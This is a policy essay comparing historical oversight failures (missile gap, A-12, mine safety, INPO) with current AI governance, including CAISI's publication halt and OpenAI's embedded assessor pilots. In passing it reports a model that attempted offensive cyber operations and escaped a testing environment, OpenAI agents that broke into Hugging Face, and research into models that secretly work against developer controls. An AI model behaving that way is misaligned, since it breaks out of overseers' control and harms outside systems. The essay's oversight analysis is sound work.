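The "missile gap" of 1957–1961 shows how badly a government can misjudge a rival. The dispute was about buying weapons, so it is more direct evidence about race forecasts than about oversight of companies. In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and within weeks it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. That December, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviets could have 500 ICBMs ready sometime between mid-1960 and mid-1961, according to the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970).

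The agencies had lowered their forecasts by February 1960, but not nearly enough. *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), a declassified CIA history, compares the forecasts with the number of launchers that analysts eventually established.

| | Actual Soviet launchers | Joint forecast of the intelligence agencies | Air Force forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140 to 200 | 185 |
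| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250 to 350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350 to 450 | 640 |

The joint forecast for mid-1961 was 35 to 50 times too high. The United States never had fewer ICBMs in place than the Soviet Union during these years, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*.

American analysts saw the Soviets testing a powerful missile and assumed they would build a lot of them. But the missile was huge and hard to handle, and it couldn't be kept fueled for long, so the Soviets decided to deploy only a few and wait for a better design. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, claimed to be mass-producing ICBMs, and two CIA papers in 1959 presented his claim as fact. He wanted Americans to believe it, so the Soviets also gained from the high estimates.

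By early 1960 the agencies had not identified any operational launch sites. A working group reviewed about 95 suspected sites that spring, after the Air Force reluctantly shared its list. The group could confirm only the test range and rated none of the others "probable". But American spy planes had photographed only part of the Soviet Union, and the analysts decided that a lack of firm evidence didn't mean a lack of missiles. This was reasonable up to a point, but it meant that finding no sites could hardly lower the estimate.

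Better evidence came from spy satellites, which returned their first usable photographs in August 1960, and from Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who told the CIA and the British that the missile gap was a hoax. In September 1961 the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The Air Force still predicted a faster buildup than the other agencies, according to the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61, September 21* (1961).

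### Who wanted the high figures?

The Air Force, which would operate most of the new American missiles, usually gave the highest forecasts of Soviet missile numbers. In August 1960 it predicted 700 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1963. The director of the CIA favored 400, and the Army and Navy chose 200. In the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, the journalist Fred Kaplan pointed out that a bigger Soviet force justified a bigger budget for the Air Force, whereas the Army had nothing to gain from it.

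Air Force estimates leaked to Congress and the press. Influential senators, including Stuart Symington, Lyndon Johnson and John F. Kennedy, supported generals who criticized President Eisenhower's defense policy. Kennedy used the missile gap in his 1960 presidential campaign. About two years later, on a secret White House tape, he joked that he had been one of the "patriotic and misguided" men who spread the myth.

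Self-interest can't explain the whole mistake. The Air Force's figure for mid-1961 was within the range of the joint forecast, and even the Army and Navy's forecast for mid-1963 was more than twice the true number. Kennedy's defense secretary, Robert McNamara, said in WGBH's *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise* that he thought the Air Force had misread thin evidence in good faith. British analysts made better estimates of Soviet ICBMs from much the same evidence, but did poorly on shorter-range missiles.

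There is less evidence against the contractors. Gene Poteat, an engineer who had worked on missile guidance at Bell Telephone Laboratories, told the JFK Library forum that people in the industry really believed the Soviets were ahead. They worked on Air Force contracts and under Air Force influence, so the belief may have spread from the government to the companies. Time's *Atlas at the Gap* describes "missilemen" who wanted to fill the gap with more Atlas missiles but hadn't yet convinced the Air Force's leaders.

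The CIA also consulted a panel led by Laurence Hyland of the contractor Hughes Aircraft. In August 1959 the panel noticed that the Soviets had carried out only 15 missile tests since its last meeting, not the 20 to 30 it had expected. It concluded that they were not running a crash program, which helped lower the forecasts. The Arms Control Association warns that governments often ask companies to assess threats when those companies could win contracts to counter them. That is a good reason to check such advice, but none of these accounts shows a contractor supplying the inflated figures. The missile gap therefore looks more like a military service promoting its own programs than capture by industry.

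### What the United States bought

McNamara took office in January 1961 and concluded within about a month that the gap was in America's favor. His deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, told WGBH that they reached this view in February or March. Yet on March 28 Kennedy (1961) still wrote in *Special Message to the Congress on the Defense Budget* that the country "has not led the world in missile strength". He asked Congress for ten more Polaris missile submarines, for a total of 29, and for enough factory capacity to build Minuteman missiles twice as fast.

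McNamara's budget review, which the State Department has since published, proposed about $2 billion in extra defense spending, $1.1 billion of it for nuclear forces and air defense. American bombers were concentrated on about 60 unprotected bases, where a surprise attack could destroy them, while submarines could hide. According to the review, deterrence depended on being able to strike back after an attack, and only very indirectly on who had more missiles beforehand. The proposal did not rely on a count of Soviet missiles, so the submarines may have been a sensible purchase even without a missile gap.

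The number of Minuteman missiles is harder to defend. McNamara recalled that the general in charge of the bombers and missiles wanted 10,000, while the head of the Air Force asked for 3,000. McNamara recommended 1,000, and the country bought them. Carl Kaysen, a White House adviser, thought perhaps 400 would be enough. McNamara said he had to plan for something close to the worst case, because new missiles took five to seven years to arrive and nobody knew how many the Soviets would have by then.

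A later memo suggests how cautious this was. In *Memorandum from Gordon to President Johnson, December 9*, Gordon noted that under expected conditions, American forces could meet their goal for retaliation without any Minuteman missiles. The historian Tim Naftali told the JFK Library forum that Kennedy had asked McNamara why they still had to buy so many. In Naftali's account, the answer was political, since nobody wanted to risk falling behind in a few years. Officials kept arguing for more missiles after learning that the United States was ahead, because they could always point to a future danger.

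Some officials resisted. Eisenhower's government skipped part of an early generation of missiles and relied on bombers in the meantime. Time's *What About the Missile Gap?* reports that his defense secretary, Neil McElroy, had told Congress that the Soviets could soon have three times as many missiles as America, but argued that this would not weaken America's ability to retaliate. In January 1960, McElroy's successor, Thomas Gates, denied that there was a gap. He cited new estimates of what the Soviets would probably build, whereas the old ones had covered what they could build. Senators accused the administration of changing how it measured the gap. Eisenhower couldn't answer them with photographs from the U-2 spy plane without revealing the secret flights.

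Kennedy also refused some military programs. The budget that expanded the submarine fleet cut two squadrons of Titan missiles and reduced the B-70 bomber to a research project, according to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *March 28, 1961*. So the Air Force and its suppliers did not get everything they wanted, even when the race was exaggerated.

### Race talk about AI

The Trump administration titled its July 2025 AI Action Plan "Winning the Race". When Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force in October 2026, he said its task was to ensure "that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", according to STL.News (2026). Jay Clayton, who leads the Force, told The Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high". He also said the American people's interests should come first, according to The Straits Times' *US AI task force, led by Jay Clayton, to report*.

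Developers have also used the argument. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to protect developers from state AI laws, partly on the grounds that complying with them could benefit China. The proposal would have saved OpenAI money whether or not compliance would have benefited China.

During the missile gap debate, American politicians claimed that the Soviet Union was ahead. Trump claims the opposite about AI, telling executives that "we have a very big lead, and we're going to keep our lead". A big lead should leave more time for testing. If American developers were a year ahead, a four-week test would use up less than a tenth of that lead. But people can oppose the test in either case, by saying that the country must catch up or that it must keep its lead. If officials make the same decision whatever the size of the lead, their estimate of the rival's progress isn't affecting it.

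It is harder to identify a check that officials weakened because of the race. The best candidate is the choice of voluntary rules over binding ones. The Straits Times reports that Trump has made staying ahead of China a priority, rejected calls for new regulation, and supported voluntary audits and internal controls instead. But this is a reporter's account of his priorities, and he might have opposed binding rules even without competition from China.

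The reported reasons for the plan to move CAISI's senior staff to the White House, and for the order to stop publishing its assessments, were about coordination and control of testing. Concern about China may have contributed to both decisions, but the reported reasons aren't evidence that it did. Birhane and colleagues found appeals to competitiveness in eight news articles, but this finding doesn't show which decisions the appeals affected.

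### Fear of a rival can also tighten checks

The White House first threatened export controls on Anthropic's Mythos model over a Chinese-linked company's access to it. That threat is consistent with the race argument, because officials who fear China have good reason to demand better security from developers, even if they want fewer tests that slow American companies down. But the government later placed controls on Mythos and Fable over weak safeguards, and it also delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6. In these cases, at least, officials were willing to hold up leading American models.

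Some developers have asked for delay themselves. Dario Amodei's essay of September 2026 urged the leading companies to slow down together, which suggests that developers don't always use the race to avoid checks. David Sacks suspected a cartel, but even a cartel would want officials to put less weight on speed. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called AI leaders' warnings of existential danger alarmist and wanted the industry to police itself. He was less worried than some of the people he might have been expected to defer to. The enthusiasm for speed may come largely from the government, just as the highest missile forecasts came from the Air Force.

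The Force's mission to keep America first has not stopped it from considering oversight. It is reviewing how companies report breaches and other incidents. Gold (2026), in *The national intelligence chief steering AI*, reports that the Force is focusing on using current law to get AI companies to behave responsibly. The mission will be harder to reconcile with oversight if the Force wants a check that would delay a release.

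### What a useful record would contain

To find out whether the race weakens oversight, researchers would need a list of the checks officials considered, including those they rejected. For each check, the list should give the delay officials expected it to cause, the reasons they wrote down at the time, and the source of their estimate of the rival. Researchers could later compare that estimate with what the rival had built, as the CIA's historians did with Soviet launchers.

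Such a list could help distinguish a sincere fear of losing the race from industry influence. Officials who feared losing would drop the slowest checks first and keep those that took no time, such as incident reports. They would also bring back some of the slow checks if they learned that the lead had grown. Officials under the industry's influence would drop whatever the companies disliked most, even if it delayed nothing.

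The Commerce Department's testing center could itself supply some of the evidence about China. It can test open Chinese models without anyone's permission, so it doesn't have to take American developers' word for how good those models are. It can't do this with models that Chinese companies keep private, and the most alarming forecasts may well be about those. The Force's coming report would help if it included the size of the American lead and who measured it.

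## Does secret work shield companies and agencies from scrutiny?

A race with a foreign rival also gives officials a reason to work in secret, since the rival could learn from what they publish. But secrecy hides mistakes as well as sensitive facts, and when a joint project goes wrong, the company and the agency may both want to hide the failure.

### Who is left to object

Two kinds of secrecy overlap in a close partnership. The government classifies information whose disclosure could harm national security, and companies protect trade secrets, such as how they train a model. Federal law makes it a crime for officials to disclose trade secrets without authorization, so the public may not see a test report even after the government declassifies it.

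The agency under review largely controls who sees its classified work. Under the executive order *Access to Classified Information*, agency heads decide which employees are eligible, and an employee also needs a "demonstrated need-to-know" and must sign a nondisclosure agreement. A special access program is a highly sensitive project with stricter access requirements than is normal for its classification level, according to the Congressional Research Service (2013). An official who runs one could exclude an analyst who asks difficult questions by deciding that the analyst doesn't need to know.

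Few legislators have aides who hold the right clearances and understand the technology. For the most closely guarded special access programs, the law lets the defense secretary inform only the leaders of a few committees. An employee who thinks something is wrong can lawfully tell an inspector general or a cleared committee, but not a reporter or an outside expert.

Suppose five independent offices see a project's figures, and each has a 30 percent chance of getting leaders to act on a problem. The chance that at least one succeeds is 83 percent. If secrecy limits the figures to two offices, that chance falls to 51 percent. Secrecy also makes each remaining official's silence more valuable to the company, as in Laffont and Tirole's model, because fewer other people could reveal the problem.

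### The A-12

The Navy's A-12 was a stealth attack plane designed to fly from aircraft carriers. It was a special access program from the start, according to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Review of the A-12 Aircraft Program* (1991). In January 1988 the Navy hired McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics to develop the plane and build eight test aircraft, with a first flight due in June 1990. Under the contract, the companies had to pay any costs above a ceiling of about $4.8 billion.

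The companies had too little experience with the composite materials the A-12 needed. They also allowed only nine months from design to assembly, instead of the usual 14, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the A-12 Went Down* (1991). By the summer of 1989 they were late with engineering drawings, tools and parts. That December, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney ordered a review of four aircraft programs, including the A-12. Several people in the Pentagon already expected, or would soon expect, the A-12's costs to exceed the ceiling.

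| Date | Expected cost above the ceiling | What officials did with the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| March and July 1989 | Up to $200 million, from a Navy cost analyst | The program manager gave his superiors a lower figure |
| October 1989 | $500 million, from the Pentagon comptroller's staff | The comptroller's office withdrew it after the Navy secretary and John Betti, the Pentagon's head of purchasing, disagreed |
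| March 1990 | At least $1 billion, from the Pentagon analyst Gary Christle | Officials mentioned it to Cheney but did not stress it |
| April 13, 1990 | $100 million to $300 million, from General Dynamics; nothing, from McDonnell Douglas | Betti reported the companies' views to Cheney and left out Christle's |
| May 4, 1990 | Very likely some overrun, from both companies | Navy officials kept it from the Navy's own head of purchasing |

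GAO later recounted that on April 26 Cheney told Congress the plane would fly by early 1991 and its development would stay within the ceiling. After the companies' admission on May 4, the program manager, Captain Lawrence Elberfeld, suggested briefing the Navy's head of purchasing candidly. His superior, Rear Admiral John Calvert, stopped him. On May 31 the Navy ordered six more aircraft for $1.2 billion. The next day the companies formally announced a long delay and an overrun they couldn't absorb.

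Cheney refused to rescue the program, and the Navy canceled the contract in January 1991. By then the Navy expected the work to cost $7.5 billion and the companies expected $5.4 billion, according to GAO.

### What the access limits contributed

Christle's office routinely checked the cost reports of large defense contractors, but it could not check those for the A-12 because the program was classified, according to *The A-12 Cost Overrun* (Abba, 2026). Abba worked for Christle and greatly admired him. The Navy had been sending the companies' reports to the defense secretary's office every quarter, but special access rules restricted who there could read them. Christle's office first saw them on March 26, 1990. By comparing the figures with those of earlier aircraft at the same stage, he found the billion-dollar overrun within about two days.

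Betti later explained that he had seen Christle as a "new kid on the block" on the A-12 program. Secrecy had kept Christle away from it, and his unfamiliarity then gave Betti a reason to discount his warning.

The security rules also gave a contractor control over its overseers' notes. In January 1990 a team of Pentagon cost analysts visited General Dynamics and had to hand over their notes for a security review before they left. One set disappeared, and the company later concluded that it had contained nothing classified. The inspector general objected to any procedure that gave a contractor such control, and recommended that the defense secretary look at oversight of special access programs in general. GAO's *Need for DOD Inspections of Special Access Contracts* describes another plant that kept poor track of its classified documents. GAO thought regular independent inspections might have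 prevented this.

Chester Paul Beach, a Navy lawyer who led the Navy's inquiry into the A-12, concluded that the existing controls could have revealed the problems if people had used them properly. He mostly blamed the companies, the program manager and the manager's superiors. His report also recommended closing any gaps in oversight that security rules had caused, so he treated the access limits as a cause of the failure, but not the main one. Air & Space Forces Magazine lists excessive secrecy among four causes that investigators and officials named. Aides to Cheney and the Navy secretary couldn't get access to the program, and people passed on information orally instead of in writing.

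### Would an open program have gone better?

Secrecy can't explain why leaders ignored the warnings they did receive. The comptroller's staff had enough access to predict a $500 million overrun six months before Christle's estimate, and Cheney was in the room when officials mentioned that estimate. Secrecy probably delayed the estimate and made it easier to dismiss, but the Navy and the companies had their own reasons to dismiss it, since the Navy wanted the plane and the companies wanted to be paid.

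The contract rewarded optimistic cost forecasts. Each month the government paid the companies up to 80 percent of their allowable costs, but it had to pay less once the official forecast exceeded the contract's ceiling. For $100 million of costs, it would have paid $80 million before it changed its forecast in August 1990 and about $72 million afterward. Auditors later found that the government had overpaid the companies by $227 million, mostly because the companies hadn't used an acceptable forecast.

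Unclassified programs have similar problems. The Coast Guard's patrol boats were not classified, yet Bollinger reported a false figure for their hulls. In a general study of weapons buying, GAO urged the government to reward candor and penalize "undue optimism". Breaking Defense's *Pentagon continues to struggle with key weapons development timelines* (2026) reports GAO's finding that major programs now take more than 12 years on average to deliver anything, a figure that may be too low because some programs haven't updated their delivery dates to reflect delays. An editorial in the Los Angeles Times (1990) quoted the Navy's report on the A-12, which called the failure part of an "abiding cultural problem".

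To measure how much delay secrecy adds, researchers could take classified and unclassified programs of similar size and compare how long an independent analyst's warning took to reach someone who acted on it. The A-12 program suggests the added delay might be several months, but it is only one case.

Some of the bad news about the A-12 became public through company disclosures to shareholders, which the Navy didn't control. General Dynamics had to disclose expected losses, and in mid-1990 it reported $450 million for the A-12. McDonnell Douglas, which had agreed to share profits and losses equally, reported none. Les Aspin, the chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, noticed the mismatch and asked the inspector general to explain it.

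### The halt to CAISI's reports

In June 2026, the White House told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the administration carried out the president's new executive order on AI, according to Hindustan Times. The center kept testing models and sharing results within the government. Analysts doubted that it would go back to sharing results with the public and other researchers if security agencies gained more control.

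The administration had already removed an announcement with much less obvious security value. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* reported on May 11 that the Commerce Department's notice of that month's three new testing agreements had disappeared. People familiar with the matter later said White House officials had ordered its removal. An attacker could learn very little from knowing that three companies had agreed to tests.

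Members of both parties objected to the halt. On June 30, Republican Senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let the center publish again (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). In August, Democratic Representative Ro Khanna questioned the Commerce Department about a narrower change, after reading that the center no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, 2026).

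Khanna's letter (2026) shows why outsiders want these results. It quotes a passage about a model that attempted offensive cyber operations during tests by UK AISI and CAISI. According to the letter, the same model later escaped a testing environment.

There is little evidence that the halt was a favor to American developers. OpenAI was lobbying to preserve the center's power at the time. The letter from the Office of Senator Ted Budd (2026) cites the center's May report on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, and stopping such reports would spare a foreign competitor scrutiny. The halt could still help American companies later by keeping customers from seeing an unflattering assessment of their models.

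The administration has also withheld documents about its voluntary testing framework. In September it reached an agreement with the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project, which had sued for records under the Freedom of Information Act. It later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Some details of the framework may be sensitive, such as the score at which officials consider a model dangerous. But unless outsiders know the basic rules, they can't tell whether officials apply them equally to every company.

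### What testers can safely publish

Publishing some findings would help attackers. If testers published a prompt that makes a model explain how to spread a virus more easily, anyone could copy it before the developer fixed the flaw. It might also work on other companies' models, which may still have the flaw. Even a beginner could use a list of the biological questions a model answers well to decide where to start.

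Testers can tell the public a lot about a system's weaknesses without explaining how to exploit them. For example, UK AISI reported that it had got past the safeguards of every system it tested, but gave no instructions for doing so.

The British institute has also withheld facts that would not have helped an attacker much. When it first published results, in May 2024, it identified the five models only by color, so customers couldn't tell which had done badly. This spared the companies embarrassment, and the institute may have needed to do it to keep its early access.

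A center could keep its attack methods secret and still publish how many days it had for testing, whether the developer switched off the safeguards, how many serious flaws it found, and how many the developer fixed. Readers could then judge how much to trust a clean result. The AEC could likewise have published the damage estimates it withheld in 1965 without revealing how to sabotage a reactor.

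### Classified models and an intelligence chief

CAISI can also test models in classified settings, and the Pentagon is putting models on its classified networks. If a model misreads intelligence there, its military users and perhaps the company's cleared staff are the most likely to notice, and both may have reasons to keep quiet. The A-12's builders couldn't hide its delay forever because it had to fly by a certain date, but a model that summarizes intelligence badly may never face such an obvious test.

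Appointing Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead the Super Intelligence Force could make AI policy more secretive. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, criticized the appointments of Clayton and the Pentagon's Emil Michael in the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026). He argued that the administration is treating model safety as a national security matter that needs secrecy and executive discretion, which overshadows risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. He said officials should explain such decisions "in the public eye".

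The administration can reply that cyberattacks and biological weapons are national security matters, and that Clayton sees intelligence about foreign spies that a civilian center might not. This is a good argument for giving him a say in AI policy, but it is much weaker for decisions such as whether a chatbot misleads borrowers, where there is little to hide from a foreign enemy. Toh's concern about secrecy will be less serious if the Force publishes most of its coming report, which is supposed to cover civil liberties.

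### Who can look inside?

Several public bodies have staff with security clearances and can examine at least part of this work.

| Body | What it can examine | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon inspector general | Military contracts and use of AI, including special access programs | The defense secretary can block some investigations on security grounds, but must tell Congress |
| Commerce Department inspector general | CAISSI and its testing | Has no authority over White House offices |
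| GAO | Spending and performance at both departments | Intelligence agencies have often resisted its audits |
| House and Senate intelligence committees | Intelligence agencies, including the National Security Agency's reported use of Mythos | Do most of their work in private and don't normally oversee the Commerce Department |

None of these bodies appears to have published an assessment of CAISI's classified tests or of how well frontier models work on the Pentagon's secret networks. One of them may have written a classified report, but the public might not know its subject. The Pentagon inspector general's website, for example, lists a February 1990 report only as "CLASSIFIED REPORT" (Department of Defense Inspector General, 1990).

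The A-12 case shows that investigators with security clearances can tell the public a good deal about secret work. Although the A-12 was a special access program, the inspector general published cost forecasts, the dates of private briefings and the names of officials who had ignored warnings. But the investigation began only in June 1990, after the companies had admitted the overrun. Congress could ask GAO to start investigating secret AI work before anything goes wrong and to publish an unclassified summary. That would still leave a gap in oversight of the White House, which has no inspector general of its own, even though officials there ordered CAISI to stop publishing and recently asked CAISI's staff to report to them informally.

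## Does an outside group with real access keep close oversight honest?

Inspectors general and congressional auditors belong to the same state that wants its partnerships with AI companies to succeed. Tripartism gives an outside public interest group the regulator's information, a seat in its negotiations and the same standing as the regulator to enforce the rules. No group has all of these rights over frontier AI, but American coal miners and Alaskan fishing towns have had some of them in their own industries for decades.

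### Unions and safety inspections

American workplaces offer a rough test, because the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) inspects workplaces with and without unions. Weil (1991) found in *Enforcing OSHA* that unionized workplaces were more likely to receive safety and health inspections and to enforce OSHA's standards. Tripartism would predict this, since a union can tell workers what the law requires and support those who call an inspector.

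A legal right may do much less for workers who have no organization. In 1991 Oregon began to require safety committees at work. *Are mandated health and safety committees substitutes for or supplements to labor unions?* (1999) compared inspection records from the two years before and the two years after. The committees significantly widened the gap in enforcement between union and nonunion workplaces. This fits Ayres and Braithwaite's warning about groups with no power of their own.

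More enforcement doesn't necessarily mean fewer injuries, so the best evidence comes from coal mines. The United Mine Workers' safety committees inspect mines themselves, accompany federal inspectors and attend the meetings before and after an inspection. In extreme cases, the union's contract with mine operators lets them shut down a dangerous section of a mine, which is faster than going to court.

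*Coal Mine Safety* (Morantz 2013) compared union and nonunion underground bituminous coal mines in the United States from 1993 to 2010, accounting for each mine's geology and mining methods. Union mines had 14 to 32 percent fewer traumatic injuries and 29 to 83 percent fewer deaths than similar nonunion mines. The difference was larger at big mines.

Union mines also reported more injuries in total. Morantz thinks this reflects different reporting practices, so she relied on deaths and traumatic injuries, which those practices affect least. Similarly, if outsiders gained real access to an AI developer, reported incidents might rise even as its models became safer.

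Morantz's results don't show that the committees' access to inspections saved the lives. Unions also train miners and press companies to fix known hazards, and union mines may differ from others in ways she couldn't measure. Studies of the 1970s and 1980s mostly found either no benefit or more reported injuries at union mines. Other researchers can't easily check her work because the government agency that supplied the union data doesn't let her share it.

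Miners also have a stronger motive than most outside groups to keep inspectors honest, because they can die if an inspector is too lenient. They work in the mine every day and know which tunnel the company would rather not show anyone. Most people whom a dangerous AI model could harm never enter the building where a company trains it.

### A citizens' council that the oil industry pays for

In March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Prince William Sound, Alaska, and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil. In the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, Congress blamed the accident partly on complacency among industry and government staff, and called for local citizens to help combat that complacency. The Prince William Sound Regional Citizens' Advisory Council does this work. Its members are towns, Alaska Native groups, fishing associations and other organizations that a spill could harm,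 and they choose their own representatives.

Alyeska, the company that runs the oil terminal, pays for the council. The payments began at $2 million a year, under a contract that lasts as long as oil flows through the Alaskan pipeline. The contract guarantees the council's independence and gives it the same access to the terminal as government agencies have.

Alyeska can't easily stop funding the council, so its money is less of a reason for suspicion than company money would normally be. The 1990 law accepts Alyeska's contract with the council in place of a council set up on Congress's terms. If the contract ended, those terms would apply, and the companies' oil spill plans would have federal approval only while the companies funded the council. The Coast Guard must also certify each year that the existing council represents local interests. This guards against the council becoming a front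 for the industry, but it also gives officials some power over a council that annoys them.

The council can't enforce anything or vote on permits, and the law bars the councils it creates from suing, except over contracts. The council pays for its own studies and takes the results to regulators, Congress and the press. The 1990 law required two escort vessels for loaded single-hulled tankers, but not for the safer double-hulled ships that companies were replacing them with. The council campaigned to keep both escorts, and in 2010 Congress extended the requirement to double-hulled tankers in the Sound. The council also worked with the industry and government agencies to install a radar that detects icebergs near the shipping lane.

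The Sound hasn't had another spill on that scale. Double hulls and better tugs explain at least part of this, and there is no similar place without a council to compare it with. But the council's record shows that a group can take an industry's money for decades and still ask for expensive precautions, as long as the industry can't cut off the money in response.

### What made the nuclear industry discipline itself

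After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the companies that ran American reactors set up their own inspectorate, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). No public interest group takes part in it. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees explained that the companies accepted INPO's discipline because another serious accident could have turned the public against every reactor in the country. Even the best-run company therefore depended on how safely the others ran their reactors.

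INPO's teams, which include experienced staff from other plants, examine and rate each plant. INPO keeps the ratings from the public but has shown them to the companies' chief executives at a yearly meeting. An executive whose plant was rated lowest had to face the others, who knew that his carelessness could ruin them too.

Embarrassment didn't always work. INPO had criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years when the nuclear regulator, the NRC, learned that operators had slept on duty and shut the plant down in 1987. INPO then sent the owner's directors a scathing assessment of management, and the company's top executives soon left. Rees thought INPO's influence rested partly on the NRC, because a company that ignored its peers could expect worse from the regulator.

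Reactors became more reliable in the 1980s, but it is hard to say how much INPO contributed, because the NRC had become stricter too. INPO could also miss serious problems. In 2002, after years of inspections by both INPO and the NRC, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten a football-sized hole in the lid of the reactor vessel.

Outsiders had little chance of noticing such failures. An advocacy group, the Critical Mass Energy Project, sued the NRC for copies of INPO reports, and in 1992 a federal appeals court in Washington sided with the agency. The court ruled that the government could withhold commercial information that a company gives it voluntarily and wouldn't normally publish. People who want to see what AI developers voluntarily tell the government's testers may face the same obstacle.

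### Amodei's proposal and Anthropic's steps

Dario Amodei's September 2026 essay called for embedded evaluators, a joint slowdown and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to accepting embedded evaluators without waiting for anyone else. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) describes the pledge as giving independent evaluators the same access as employees. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

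Amodei has since published a second part of the essay. According to Mowshowitz, it sets out five things that AI legislation should include and describes steps Anthropic has taken toward them voluntarily. Anthropic's evaluation contract with Accenture could provide far more staff than a nonprofit can afford. But Accenture could lose a very large fee if it displeases Anthropic, and unlike in Prince William Sound, no law stops the client from ending the arrangement.

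### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI had a particular reason to make its promise, because in July its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Three outside researchers, two of them from METR, investigated. They had six days on site in total and so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (Mother Jones' parent organization is suing OpenAI over copyright.) One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the analysis agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

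On September 22 OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that one of the principles would give the company time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. On November 16 OpenAI announced pilots with four research organizations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI linked the pilots to its commitments under the White House Accord.

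| Assessor | Question | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Do models secretly work against their developer's controls, and would anyone notice? | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and staff, for four months | Two reports |
| METR | Did OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run produce bad behavior that its own tests missed? | Versions of the model saved during that run, with samples of its behavior and monitoring records | After OpenAI removes confidential information |
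| Transluce | How good are OpenAI's own tests for deception and manipulation? | A handful of models, selected tests and past transcripts, for six weeks | One report, with no results on models OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | What is happening inside a model during training, and how can OpenAI fix it? | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Some findings, though mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

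Transluce explains its terms in unusual detail in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. It accepts no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment and a workspace. OpenAI must approve the Transluce staff who take part and can refuse requests for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It also says that its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

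Transluce writes its own report, but OpenAI sees it first and can ask for the removal of non-public information. Transluce also may not publish results about internal models, which is a more serious restriction because a model can do harm during testing or internal use, before its release. However, the full findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also take disputes to that committee, bypassing the managers whose work it is assessing.

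Apollo has somewhat better protection against censorship. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential evidence, but can't ask for cuts simply because a finding is unfavorable, and Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right to describe its own limits essential to the agreement. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI can still withhold information on security or intellectual property grounds, or because providing it isn't technically feasible.

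METR can set its own priorities within the training run it examines, but OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the assessment will be narrower than the one METR proposed in October. METR had written that evaluators would ideally have about as much access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

Goodfire's role looks least like oversight. Mowshowitz compares it to contract work for OpenAI, and mentions a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Helping engineers find faults may well make models safer, but a company that works on a model's training is poorly placed to judge the result.

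### Who gets to talk to whom

Critics have complained most about access to OpenAI's employees. Apollo's staff can have substantive conversations only with people OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches them, they have to involve the company first. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR story, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four organizations seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages.

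Suppose 40 of a developer's 1,000 researchers know about a serious problem. If assessors can talk to 20 researchers picked at random, they have about a 56 percent chance of meeting at least one who knows. If the company picks the 20, it can reduce that chance to zero by choosing people from other teams, and the assessors wouldn't be able to tell. Letting the company choose would also shut out informants like those who helped the mine inspectors Braithwaite studied.

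Apollo also can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. The rule is fair in that a casual remark can be wrong, but an employee with bad news has to trust that the company won't work out who said it.

Employees may be less willing to take that risk after OpenAI fired three people who worked on safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two of the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack. He now says the company is quietly abandoning Altman's promise. OpenAI responds that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

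On December 4, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), an article in the minor outlet EconoTimes, reported that Apollo says OpenAI narrowed the pilot. Researchers at Nightingale told EconoTimes that the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding. If they do, Apollo's right to explain the limits will matter, because readers might otherwise mistake an inconclusive report for a clean one.

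### How the arrangements score

| Group | Sees what the overseer sees? | Has a seat in its negotiations? | Can enforce? |
|---|---|---|---|
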